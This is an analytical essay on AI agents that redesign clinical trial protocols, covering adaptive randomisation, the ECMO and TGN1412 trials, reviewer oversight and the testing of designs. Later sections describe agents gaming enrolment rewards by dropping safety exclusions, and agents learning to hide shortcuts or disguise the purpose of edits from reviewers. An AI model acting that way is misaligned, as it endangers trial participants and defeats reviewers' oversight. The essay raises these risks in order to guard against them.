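*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of equipoise. Theoretical equipoise is an individual investigator's uncertainty. Clinical equipoise is honest disagreement among experts, which can continue after one investigator has formed a view. Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise in 1987, partly because investigators rarely stay neutral as results come in.

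An agent's prediction that a new drug will probably work doesn't end clinical equipoise unless it would persuade the experts, and today's outcome predictors are too inaccurate for that. But clinical equipoise rules out some designs that score well. For example, an agent could raise a trial's chance of success by giving the comparison group too low a dose of an existing drug, but experts would already know those patients were getting inferior care.

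Consent is simpler for an agent-edited protocol than for a learned rule, because participants agree to a fixed plan whose risks are the same whoever wrote it. Under a learned rule, they agree to a procedure whose choices nobody knows yet. The ICH guideline on good clinical practice says participants should learn their probability of getting each treatment, but under response-adaptive allocation that probability changes during the trial.

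### One exclusion, two drugs

Many trials exclude people whose kidneys work poorly. Whether this protects them or wrongly keeps them out depends largely on how the body removes the drug.

Suppose the kidneys normally remove 80% of a drug, roughly as they do with the blood thinner dabigatran. In someone with a quarter of normal kidney function, removal falls to 40% of the usual rate (20% by other routes plus a quarter of 80%). The usual dose then produces an average blood level 2.5 times as high, which could cause serious bleeding if the drug is a blood thinner. If the kidneys normally remove only 10% of a drug, the same loss of kidney function raises the level by only 8%. Dropping the exclusion of people with poor kidney function would be dangerous for the first drug and probably right for the second.

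An agent rewarded for enrolment gains as much from dropping an exclusion for weak kidneys when the drug is dangerous to those patients as when it is safe. If a third of otherwise suitable patients have weak kidneys, dropping the exclusion increases the pool of candidates by half. A penalty for toxicity would distinguish the dangerous drug from the safe one only if the simulator modelled how the kidneys remove each drug. An outcome predictor is unlikely to help, because past trials that excluded these patients have no data on how they would have responded.

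The best edit may be to admit people with weak kidneys at a lower dose and check the level of the drug in their blood. That costs money and may slow enrolment, so rewarding an agent for speed discourages this edit. A few cases without serious bleeding wouldn't show that the full dose is safe for these patients. If 20 of them take it and none has a serious bleed, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

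### Groups missing from past trials

Klein and colleagues write that trials under-represent several groups, including women, ethnic minorities and older people. They blame poor recruitment practices and designs aimed mainly at winning approval. Their main example is warfarin. Researchers tested methods for choosing its dose mostly in White and Asian patients, and guidelines for everyone rest largely on those trials. Genetic differences that affect the response to the drug make the results less applicable to many other populations.

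A model trained on such data can repeat the gap even if its algorithm has no flaws. Suppose 950 patients in a data set need 5 mg of a drug and 50 patients from a minority group need 7 mg. A model without data on group membership will fit the data best by recommending 5.1 mg for everyone, which is nearly right for the majority and 1.9 mg too low for the minority. More data with the same mix wouldn't change this. Adding each patient's group to the data would help, but the margin of error for the minority's estimate would be more than four times that for the majority's.

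Enrolment predictions can perpetuate the under-representation of some groups in trials. If a group joined past trials slowly because few hospitals near them took part, a model may predict slow enrolment for protocols aimed at that group, and an agent rewarded for speed will avoid those protocols. It is unclear how often protocol-editing agents do this in practice.

The same methods can also widen access to trials, as Trial Pathfinder's results on lung cancer criteria suggest. Klein and colleagues' post-trial fairness objective rewards good outcomes in the worst-off group, but only among the groups the designers specified. Neither approach helps people get to a clinic, so a protocol can admit older people and still enrol very few of them.

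### The 1985 trial of ECMO in newborns

Response-adaptive allocation affects participants differently, because early patients' results change the treatment that later patients get. The best-known example involved newborns whose lungs were failing. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it, so that the lungs can rest. In earlier use of ECMO without a comparison group, 28 of 40 dying babies weighing more than 2 kg had survived.

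Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues wanted a randomised trial for *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), but they were reluctant to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from every second baby. They used a rule that works like drawing balls from an urn, starting with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. They drew a ball to choose each baby's treatment, then put it back. If the baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and if the baby died, they added one for the other treatment.

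The first baby got ECMO and lived, so the next baby's chance of ECMO rose to two in three. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the chance to three in four. The next eight babies were all randomised to ECMO. Randomisation then ended, as planned, and two more babies received ECMO. All 11 babies on ECMO survived, though one had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe damage.

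The rule could easily produce a split this lopsided. If ECMO saved every baby and conventional treatment saved none, the rule would give conventional treatment to at most one of the first ten babies 36% of the time. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three of each would have cut that figure to 13%.

They also concluded that the trial "proves that ECMO improves survival". Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports the objections. A single control patient provides very little information about conventional treatment, and that baby was the sickest in the trial. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its babies with the same condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

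Consent was controversial as well. The Michigan team asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if it had assigned their child to ECMO. The team argued that conventional treatment needed no special consent, and that parents asked beforehand would feel guilty if their child died on the "wrong" treatment. Ware used the same approach in a second trial, at two Harvard hospitals, and thought it justified, but acknowledged that it meant withholding information from parents whose children were assigned to conventional treatment.

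The Harvard trial randomised babies evenly until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later babies the other. Four of ten babies died on conventional treatment and none of nine on ECMO. Of the next 20, all on ECMO, 19 survived. The designers had expected only 20% to survive on conventional treatment, based partly on records of 13 earlier babies, but 60% did. Donald Berry argued in a reply to Ware that the evidence for ECMO was already ample and that randomising babies to anything else was unethical.

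Many doctors remained unconvinced, and researchers in the UK ran a larger trial with conventional randomisation. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports that, among 185 infants from 55 hospitals, 68% survived with ECMO and 41% with conventional care. If the groups were equal in size, about 25 more infants would have lived had the conventional-care group survived at the ECMO group's rate. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled all four randomised trials and estimated that treating three babies with ECMO prevents one death.

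The Michigan team was therefore right about ECMO. But Macrae and Field (2016), looking back at the UK trial in *Our study 20 years on*, say that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back wider use of ECMO. The rule was meant to keep a few babies from getting the worse treatment, but it produced evidence too weak to protect later babies in the same way.

### Whether to favour the better-looking treatment

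The argument for response-adaptive allocation is strongest when one treatment is much better and results arrive quickly. *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials* (Varatharajah and Berry, 2022) replayed data from a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,435 stroke patients, using a program that learned separately for patients with and without an irregular heartbeat. It reports that 73% more patients got the most suitable treatment than under random assignment. That figure does not measure survival, and moving patients to the best treatment saves few lives if the treatments differ only slightly. The program's outcomes also came from success rates estimated from the same trial.

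Critics have three main statistical objections to assigning more patients to whichever treatment is ahead, and one critic advises trialists to "Just Say No". The first objection is that early results are often misleading. Suppose one treatment helps 25% of patients and another helps 35%. After five patients on each, the worse treatment will be ahead about a quarter of the time. A rule that reacts strongly to early results will then assign more patients to the worse treatment. The trial will collect little data on the better one, so the mistake will be slow to correct.

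Robertson and colleagues simulated 200-patient trials with these success rates. In a large wrong-way imbalance, the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one, by over 10% of the trial's total (more than 20 patients here).

| Rule | Average successes | Chance of a large wrong-way imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Thompson's rule | 65 | 14% |
| Urn rule, as in the ECMO trial | 61 | 1% |
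| Rule aiming at a calculated best split | 61 | 0.3% |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 70 | none |

Thompson's rule captured half the possible gain, but in the worst 2.5% of trials, at least 182 more patients received the worse treatment than the better one. The rule did better in trials of 654 patients, averaging 220 successes compared with 196 when treatment was assigned by coin toss. These trials had a 4% chance of a large imbalance towards the worse treatment. The risk of such an imbalance also shrinks when the treatments differ more in effectiveness.

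The second objection is that unequal allocation reduces power. A trial with 90% power under an equal split has about 74% if four patients get one treatment for every one who gets the other, assuming outcomes vary equally on both. Restoring the power takes 56% more patients. A 200-patient trial would need about 312, of whom 62 rather than 100 would get the worse treatment. This may be better for the participants, but everyone else waits longer for the result.

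Robertson and colleagues reply that these criticisms mostly concern Thompson's rule and its relatives, and that other rules preserve power. They are right, but the rules in the table that avoid a large imbalance gain only about one success in 200 patients. More power also doesn't always help participants. If two treatments succeed in 70% and 90% of patients, the split with the most power puts about 60% of patients on the worse treatment. An agent rewarded only for power could learn to choose that split.

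The third objection is drift, a change in patients or care over time that can make a useless drug look effective. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations of 100-patient trials in which the success rate on both treatments rose by 24 percentage points from start to finish. The type I error rate rose from 5% to almost 25% under one rule designed to benefit participants, but stayed close to 5% under a rule that aimed for a calculated best split. Drift this large is rare in short trials, but might occur in epidemics or in trials lasting many years. A re-randomisation test, which reruns the allocation rule thousands of times on the same outcomes, protects against drift but can reduce power.

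Some ethicists also object that once the odds move away from 50:50, the trial has a preferred treatment and equipoise is lost. Robertson and colleagues answer that clinical equipoise never required experts to be evenly divided. That answer works for modest shifts but is less convincing at odds of 95:5, because the outside experts who still disagree haven't seen the interim results and might stop disagreeing if they did.

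### Weighing efficacy and safety together

Most of these rules consider only whether a treatment works. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, add safety to Thompson's rule for trials that compare several doses. One statistical model estimates each dose's efficacy for a patient with given characteristics, and another estimates its safety. To reflect uncertainty, the method repeatedly draws plausible values from both and scores each dose as

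U = w × efficacy + (1 − w) × safety

A dose's probability of selection is the share of draws in which it has the highest U. Suppose that in one draw a medium dose scores 2.6 for efficacy and 1.9 for safety, and a high dose scores 3.0 and 1.3. If w, the weight on efficacy, is 0.5, the medium dose has the higher U, at 2.25 compared with 2.15. If w is 0.8, the high dose does, at 2.66 compared with 2.46.

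The method randomises the first patients equally among the doses, then keeps the probability of assigning each dose above a minimum. It also calculates a range for each dose's effect that should remain valid however often researchers check the results, even if the models that choose the doses are wrong. Researchers can therefore stop early without the increase in error rates that repeated checks usually cause.

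Kanrar and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials of up to 200 patients with a placebo and three doses. The high dose worked best on average but was the least safe. A version of Thompson's rule that ignored safety gave most patients the high dose and did worse on safety than equal randomisation. The new method did best on safety but gave up some efficacy. Compared with equal randomisation using the same analysis, it needed on average less than one extra patient to reach a stopping point when effects were large, and four or five when they were small.

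When the minimum probability of assigning a patient to each arm was 0.5% and effects were large, the calculated range for the medium dose missed the true value at some point in 17% of trials, against a target of under 2%. Raising the minimum to 10% cut this to 3%. Reliable evidence therefore depended on continuing to give some patients the placebo and a dose that looked inferior.

The researchers also replayed a phase IIb trial that tested five doses of a drug and a placebo in 654 participants with alopecia areata, an immune disease that causes hair loss. The new method favoured the middle dose, which had the best balance of efficacy and safety and later won approval, while the efficacy-only rule favoured the highest. But when the method chose a dose that a participant hadn't received, another model had to estimate the outcome. The only measure of safety was the change in lymphocyte count,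 a blood measurement that could easily miss a rare but serious side effect.

The delay in measuring outcomes is a bigger problem. In the simulations, each outcome was available after ten more patients had enrolled, and the replay appears to keep that setting. The outcomes took 24 weeks to measure, so a real trial that matched this setting could enrol only ten patients every 24 weeks and would need about 30 years to reach 654. If it enrolled all 654 in one year, about 300 would have joined before the first result arrived. The method suits conditions where outcomes appear in days or weeks.

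Kanrar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less efficient than conventional randomisation and unsuited to trials smaller than the ones they simulated. It also has no fixed limit on harm, so a real trial would need a separate limit for each dose.

### What participants should know, and who answers for harm

One view is that participants in a trial with an agent-edited protocol need to know the risks but not how the protocol was written, just as they aren't told which software the statistician used. Another is that people volunteer partly out of trust, and some would care that a program had widened the entry rules to fill the trial faster. The second view is more persuasive when an edit affects the person being asked to enrol. Someone with weak kidneys should be told that earlier trials excluded people like them, so there is little evidence about their risk.

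Participants need to be told more when a learned rule allocates treatments, but Robertson and colleagues note that participants often struggle to understand even conventional trials. Stating the current odds could also influence who joins, because telling someone that they have an 80% chance of getting the new drug reveals that it is ahead. The consent form could give a range instead. With four treatments and a 10% minimum for each, every participant's chance of any one treatment is between 10% and 70%. The form should also explain that earlier patients' results affect the odds, what counts as a good result, and whether a doctor can overrule the rule. People who can safely wait might reasonably decide to join later, when the rule has learned more.

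Opinions differ on who should be held responsible when a participant is injured. Traditionally, it is the sponsor and the investigators, who approved the protocol and can refuse to follow the software. Others would hold the developer partly responsible, because a doctor can't inspect a neural network and may have little basis for overruling it. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software, but it is unclear how it would apply to a policy that a sponsor trained for its own trial. In the United States, federal rules require consent forms for riskier research to say whether compensation is available for injuries, but don't require anyone to provide it.

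Proving that the algorithm caused an injury would be hard under any of these arrangements. Suppose a learned rule raises the rate of a serious side effect from 5% to 9%. The rule caused fewer than half of the cases, and nobody can tell which ones. A patient who had to show that the rule probably caused their injury would lose, even though it harmed four people in every hundred. It would be fairer for the sponsor to compensate every participant injured by the trial treatment, without proof of fault, and recover the money from the developer if the software was defective. The sponsor should pay first because it chose the reward and stands to gain from the trial.

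## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Preventing injuries to trial participants depends largely on the reviewers who check a protocol before and during the trial, and the developers of protocol-editing agents rely on them. Xing and colleagues, for example, say that medical professionals must review every change ClinicalReTrial suggests before anyone uses it in a real trial.

### Who checks a protocol

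A protocol goes through the same checks whether a person or an agent wrote it.

| Reviewers | What they see | What they can stop | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's doctors and statisticians | All the laboratory and animal data, plus any drafts an agent rejected | Any part of the design, before the company submits it | As long as the company allows |
| Ethics committee | The protocol, the consent form and a summary of earlier research | The trial at the sites it covers | Usually a few weeks, with one main meeting |
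| Regulator | The protocol, manufacturing details and earlier results | The whole trial in its country | 30 days in the US for a first application |
| Data monitoring committee | Results for each treatment group as they arrive | Nothing directly, but it can advise the sponsor to stop | The time between meetings, often several months |

In the US, a sponsor's application to test a new drug in people takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one. For a phase I trial, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. During a hold on a running trial, nobody new can get the drug, and people already taking it normally stop. If the FDA doesn't impose a hold within the 30 days, the trial can start once an ethics committee has approved it, even if both have missed a hazard.

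Data monitoring committees mainly serve larger trials. In a small phase I trial, the investigators and the sponsor's doctors usually decide whether to go on to the next dose.

### The case for human review

The case for relying on these reviewers has three premises:

1. Some hazards are missing from the data an agent learned from.
2. Reviewers know about those hazards.
3. Reviewers can act on that knowledge before the trial harms anyone.

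Some hazards are missing from the data. ClinicalReTrial's predictor learned from past trials, so it has little relevant data when a drug works in a new way, and Xing and colleagues warn that the system may not generalise to such drugs. In some trials, human reviewers don't know about a hazard or don't act on it in time. A 2006 London trial of the drug TGN1412 involved no AI, but it is a good test of human review because the hazard was new and the protocol passed every check.

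### How TeGenero chose the dose of TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. It activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to a receptor on them called CD28. In animals, it had mainly multiplied a type of T cell that calms the immune system.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. TeGenero converted this to an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg and divided it by a safety factor of 160, although the usual guidance was a factor of at least 10. The starting dose was therefore 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower than what the monkeys had tolerated.

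Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, compares this with a calculation based on what the drug does to human cells. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

C / (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration in the blood and K is the concentration that occupies half the receptors. For TGN1412, K is 1.88 nanomolar. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg gives a C of 18.7, so the drug occupies about 91% of the receptors. That may be a reasonable start for a drug that blocks a receptor. TGN1412 activates its receptor, and Sims suggests that less than 10% would have been more appropriate. This implies a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers got.

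*Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported a laboratory measurement of the share at 45% to 80%, lower than the calculation but still far above 10%. Sims made the comparison after the trial, but some of the evidence predated it. TGN1412 was derived from a mouse antibody, and in an experiment published in 2003, human T cells responded to that antibody at a concentration equivalent to a dose of about 0.003 mg/kg.

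### What happened to the volunteers

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men received infusions ten minutes apart, six of TGN1412 and two of a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that within about 90 minutes, all six men on the drug were ill from a cytokine storm, a flood of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All six needed their blood filtered, and two needed ventilators. The worst affected spent 21 days in intensive care, and tissue died on his fingers and toes. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*.

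The last of the six men received the drug about an hour after the first. Each man's blood pressure fell within five hours of his infusion. If staff had waited five hours after the first dose, they would probably have injured one man instead of six, even without understanding the cause.

### What the reviewers asked

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs the UK regulator's review, which took about a month. The regulator's medical assessor did not question the use of healthy volunteers, the short gaps between doses or the plans for treating a cytokine storm.

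The ethics committee took six weeks. It asked why the payment to volunteers seemed so high, whether the researchers would screen for tuberculosis and HIV, and whether they could simplify the information sheet. It also asked for an immunologist to review the animal toxicology. Three immunologists responded, but only one directly addressed the trial's design. That response came on TeGenero's headed paper and described the risk of a cytokine reaction as "low", though not zero. The committee did not question the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

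These checks were less independent than they looked. Ethics committees had official advice that they could generally rely on the regulator to assess the safety of drug trials, so they were likely to miss a hazard that the regulator had missed.

### How the argument holds up

The T cells that caused the reaction to TGN1412 carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys that TeGenero used. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* says this difference was unknown in 2006, and *Cancer immunotherapy trials* says the science took six years to work out. *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (Science|Business, 2007) quotes the government's expert group, which concluded that the preclinical studies "did not predict a safe dose" even though they met the regulatory requirements.

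But the reviewers didn't need to know the full mechanism to recognize the risk. The application mentioned a cytokine storm. In November 2005, a month before TeGenero applied, the Academy of Medical Sciences had warned in a report that a drug can be so specific to humans that it has little effect in test animals, and that this was true of most drugs of this type. Several people from the UK regulator had contributed to the report. The reviewers had the time and authority to use this information, but they did not connect it to the starting dose or the gaps between doses.

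An agent that learned from the animal results would have had even less reason for caution. The case therefore supports expert review, because only someone who asked what activating a human T cell might do was likely to question the dose, but it also shows that expert reviewers may not ask.

Sometimes the first warning in a trial's results comes too late for a monitoring committee to prevent serious harm, even if it responds at once. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human dose, and a pilot study of 43 patients lasting up to four weeks had raised no concern about the liver. In the 13th week of a phase II trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage, and the researchers stopped the drug for everyone. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the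 other two survived only because they had transplants.

### The rules that followed

The expert group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, including cautious dosing and better access for regulators to independent experts (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For trials like this one, the group also advised giving the first dose to one person and waiting.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now treats this as the normal approach for the first dose in every cohort. It asks sponsors to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans, as well as the dose that animals tolerated. The protocol must set a maximum exposure and stopping rules, and explain the reasoning behind key decisions.

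Dosing one person first limits injuries because a drug's hidden danger may affect everyone who takes it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new drug causes a severe reaction in everyone who takes it. Giving it to six people at once carries a 1% chance of six injuries, while giving it to one person and waiting carries a 1% chance of one. Nobody has to predict the reaction, but the wait must be long enough for it to appear, which is why the rule would not have helped with fialuridine.

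The 2017 guideline replaced a 2007 version. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*, the agency revised it after one volunteer died and five others went to hospital during a phase I trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The rules written after the London trial had not been enough to prevent this.

### Accepting wrong advice

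The reviewers of the TGN1412 trial had only human reasoning to assess. Experiments in which doctors received advice from a computer suggest that an agent's recommendation may be harder to reject.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

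| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect. The suggestions in this study were invented, and real systems may make different mistakes at a different rate. But an agent could gain reviewers' trust in the same way if most of its edits were sensible.

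*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but incorrect advice made them less accurate than with no advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This is a particular concern for trial design, because a radiologist can look at a mammogram again, while an ethics committee has no quick way to check whether a new eligibility criterion will work.

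*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Together, these experiments suggest that the main problem is that people often can't tell which advice to trust, rather than that they trust advice too much or too little in general.

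None of these experiments involved protocol reviewers, who work in groups and have weeks instead of minutes. The extra time and people should help if someone in the group checks the agent's work independently, but won't make much difference if each member assumes that another has done it.

### More to check, and rules too complex to read

ClinicalReTrial proposed 13 edits to the trial protocol for the anaemia drug daprodustat. At 15 minutes per edit, a committee member would need more than three hours to check them, and committees often review several protocols at a meeting. A sponsor can generate another redesign for about 16 cents, but the committee needs as long to check it as any other. If sponsors submit more drafts, or more heavily edited ones, reviewers will have less time for each change.

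Regulators also face pressure to move faster. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot programme to speed up first-in-human trials. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a proposal in which outside institutions would help sponsors both develop and review their protocols. The extra expertise could improve many protocols, but an institution that helped write a protocol cannot review it independently. The committee that reviewed the TGN1412 trial relied on advice from the sponsor's side, with bad results.

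Some designs are too complex for reviewers to check by reading. A reviewer can read every rule in a BOIN table in a few minutes. A network like Yuan's bases its decisions on the whole trial record. A trial of four doses and 24 patients, in cohorts of three, can produce more than 40,000 different records before the last cohort. Checking the network's decision for each record would take about 18 weeks of full-time work, at one minute per decision.

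A reviewer could instead ask the sponsor for every record in which the network raises the dose even though the observed toxicity rate is above the target. A computer can produce that list almost instantly. But the list covers only what the reviewer thought to ask about, and the reviewers of TGN1412 failed mainly because they did not ask the right questions.

### When one language model judges another's edits

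Developers can use a language model as a judge to screen edits before people see them, as ClinicalReTrial does. This saves time, and Xing and colleagues give three examples in which the judge made a sensible decision. However, the whole system uses GPT-4o-mini as its base model, so the same model writes and judges the edits, with different instructions for each task. If it fails to detect that an edit is dangerous when writing it, it will probably fail to detect the danger when judging it too.

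Suppose the model writes 100 unsafe edits. Sixty are slips the model would detect on a second pass, and the judge catches 90% of these. The other 40 result from gaps in the model's medical knowledge, and the judge catches only 10% of them. The judge therefore misses 42 of the 100 edits. A developer who tested the judge only on obvious slips would expect it to miss ten.

The judge's database searches partly solve this problem. In the labetalol trial, a search for the drug's toxicity revealed the danger to people with asthma. But the judge searches when it identifies a gap in its knowledge, so it may not check information it has wrong. For a drug as new as TGN1412, the databases might also contain nothing useful.

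For the daprodustat trial, the judge accepted two edits from the agent that would have made the drug's effect harder to interpret. The edits lowered the minimum levels of vitamin B12 and folate required for entry. Daprodustat increases the production of red blood cells, and people who lack these vitamins can be anaemic for a reason unrelated to their kidneys. The company's experts kept the original limits.

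The judge can also reject good ideas, such as the control group the agent proposed for the brivaracetam trial. Anyone who saw only the accepted edits would not have known about this proposal.

A judge built on a different model would help to the extent that it made different mistakes. It is unclear how different they would be, since developers train many models on similar text. A label such as "passed safety validation" could also make human reviewers less careful, and so less likely to catch the judge's mistakes.

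### Whether a written rationale helps

An agent can write a reason for every edit. The reason may contain facts that reviewers can check, such as a drug interaction or a dose calculation. It may also expose a contradiction. For example, ClinicalReTrial replaced the dexmedetomidine endpoint that was described as appropriate in its own diagnosis, and a reviewer who read both the diagnosis and the edit would know that something was wrong.

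A convincing reason for an edit isn't evidence that the edit is good, or even that the reason influenced the choice. ClinicalReTrial ranks edits by the predictor's score, regardless of how the language model justified them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice and sometimes increase their trust in it.

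Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise the model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it can learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. A reviewer who judged the model by its reasoning alone would then overestimate how much its behaviour had improved.

Suppose developers train a protocol agent on reviewers' approval of its explanations, and reviewers reject any edit whose stated purpose is faster enrolment. The agent could learn to propose the same edits and describe them as improving access for patients. Developers should therefore avoid rewarding an agent for how acceptable its reasons sound, even though reviewers still need to see those reasons.

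### Better ways to review an agent's protocol

Several review practices would have exposed the mistakes in these cases. The evidence for these practices comes from the cases, not from experiments with protocol reviewers.

The most useful check is for someone to calculate the most important numbers independently, preferably before seeing the agent's answer. For TGN1412, a starting dose based on receptor data would have been 100 times lower than one based on monkey data. Such a gap doesn't show which calculation is right, but it gives reviewers a strong reason to stop and find out why the results differ. The person doing the calculation should not work for the sponsor and should use a different method from the agent's, because repeating the same method will usually repeat its mistakes.

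Reviewers should ask for numerical estimates of risk instead of words like "low". The Royal Statistical Society recommended this after the London trial, and also recommended estimating how many adverse reactions to expect at each dose. A sponsor who writes "1 in 100" has to explain where the number came from, and a committee can then ask whether that risk is acceptable for healthy volunteers.

The sponsor should also show reviewers the alternatives the agent rejected. A doctor who saw only the final protocols would have missed two of ClinicalReTrial's better ideas, the minimum seizure rate for brivaracetam and the larger trial for dexmedetomidine. A list of thousands of candidates would be useless, so the sponsor could show the best few of each type and everything the safety judge blocked.

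Finally, reviewers need a list of every change from the original protocol, with a reason for each. Changes that affect patients' safety should come first, regardless of the reward the agent received for them. Most of the daprodustat edits altered only headings or introductory lines, and a tired reader could easily have missed the two that lowered the vitamin limits. The sponsor should make the list with ordinary text-comparison software, because an agent asked to summarise its own changes might leave one out.

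## Testing a learned design before patients are enrolled

Reviewers can better evaluate an agent's design if someone has already tested it. Tests vary widely in strength, and the easiest to run reveal the least. The table lists six kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What the test can miss | Published examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simulations of the same kind | The agent has learned its training task | Any wrong assumption in the simulator | Yuan's dosing policy; Iqbal and Rainforth's interim policy |
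| Simulations built on different assumptions | The design can cope with the errors the testers thought of | Errors nobody thought of | Matsuura's phase II rules; SAFE-T |
| Scoring by an independent model | The gain isn't a quirk of one model | Mistakes that both models share | ClinicalReTrial |
| Comparison with past redesigns | The edits resemble ones that came before a success | Whether those edits caused the success | ClinicalReTrial, for a few trials |
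| Blinded comparison with expert designs | Experts prefer the agent's design or find fewer faults in it | Faults that experts overlook | None known |
| Prospective validation | The agent's designs do better in new trials | Rare harms; changes in later versions of the agent | None known |

### Tests that need no new trial

Running new simulations of the same kind is a good way to find rare failures. Yuan ran 5,000 simulated trials. If a policy raises the dose recklessly in one trial out of 1,000, a test of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one such trial. The tester has to look for it, because one bad trial in 1,000 barely changes an average.

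Running more simulations won't expose a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Suppose a dose causes dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in 40% of patients, and in half of those patients the DLTs appear only after doctors have stopped watching for them. The observed rate is 20%, so a policy with a target of 25% may raise the dose. Yuan's simulator has no late toxicities, but a second simulator that included them would reveal the problem. Someone who didn't train the policy should build the second simulator, and the developer should freeze the policy before seeing the new scenarios. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting the policy until it passes.

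Researchers can check a written protocol with a second outcome predictor, as Xing and colleagues did when they rescored their redesigns with HINT. The check would be more independent if the second model were trained on patient records, like those Trial Pathfinder uses, instead of another set of past protocols.

A comparison with past redesigns uses the results of real trials, but few such redesigns are available. Someone who guessed at random which protocol had succeeded in each of Xing and colleagues' eight pairs would get at least six right 14% of the time. A test would need about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that a predictor with 65% accuracy is better than guessing. The redesigns should also be more recent than the language model's training data, so that the model can't have learned the answers.

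Even a large set of failed trials paired with their successful redesigns would be a biased sample. Sponsors redesign a trial when they think the drug deserves another attempt, so the set would include no drugs that the sponsor should have abandoned. An agent that recommended another trial for every failed drug would score well on a test built from this set.

In a blinded comparison, experts and the agent revise the same drafts, and a panel judges the results without knowing who wrote them. An editor should first put all the revised protocols into one style, because panel members may recognise a language model's prose. The organisers could also plant faults in the drafts, such as a sample size too small for the endpoint, and count how many the experts and the agent each repair. About 85 drafts would be enough to detect a 65% preference for one side. This would cost far less than a study of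 new trials. However, the panel would miss whatever experts tend to miss. The TGN1412 protocol passed every check, and a panel might have preferred it to a more cautious design that took longer.

### A prospective study of a protocol-designing agent

Prospective validation means testing the agent on trials that haven't yet run, with the criteria for success fixed beforehand. One way would be to recruit sponsors who have drafted a phase II protocol and randomly assign each sponsor's team to revise its draft either as usual or with the agent's suggestions. Both groups should get the same extra time, because a second look improves most drafts even without an agent.

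A reasonable main outcome is whether the trial ends early because too few people join, which happened to one in seven of the trials that Speich and colleagues traced across four countries. The study would need about 300 trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to one in 14 at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 600 is nearly twice the number that Speich and colleagues traced.

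An agent can fill a trial by dropping exclusions that protect patients, so the study should measure enrolment and also set a limit on any increase in serious side effects. A panel that doesn't know which group a trial was in should judge whether each trial still answers its original question.

Sponsors would be more interested in whether the agent makes a drug more likely to succeed, but that is harder to test. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite figures showing that 28.9% of drug programmes advance from phase II to phase III. Confirming an increase of 7.4 percentage points, the average gain that ClinicalReTrial predicted for its redesigns, would take about 1,250 trials. Even then, the increase might come from easier endpoints.

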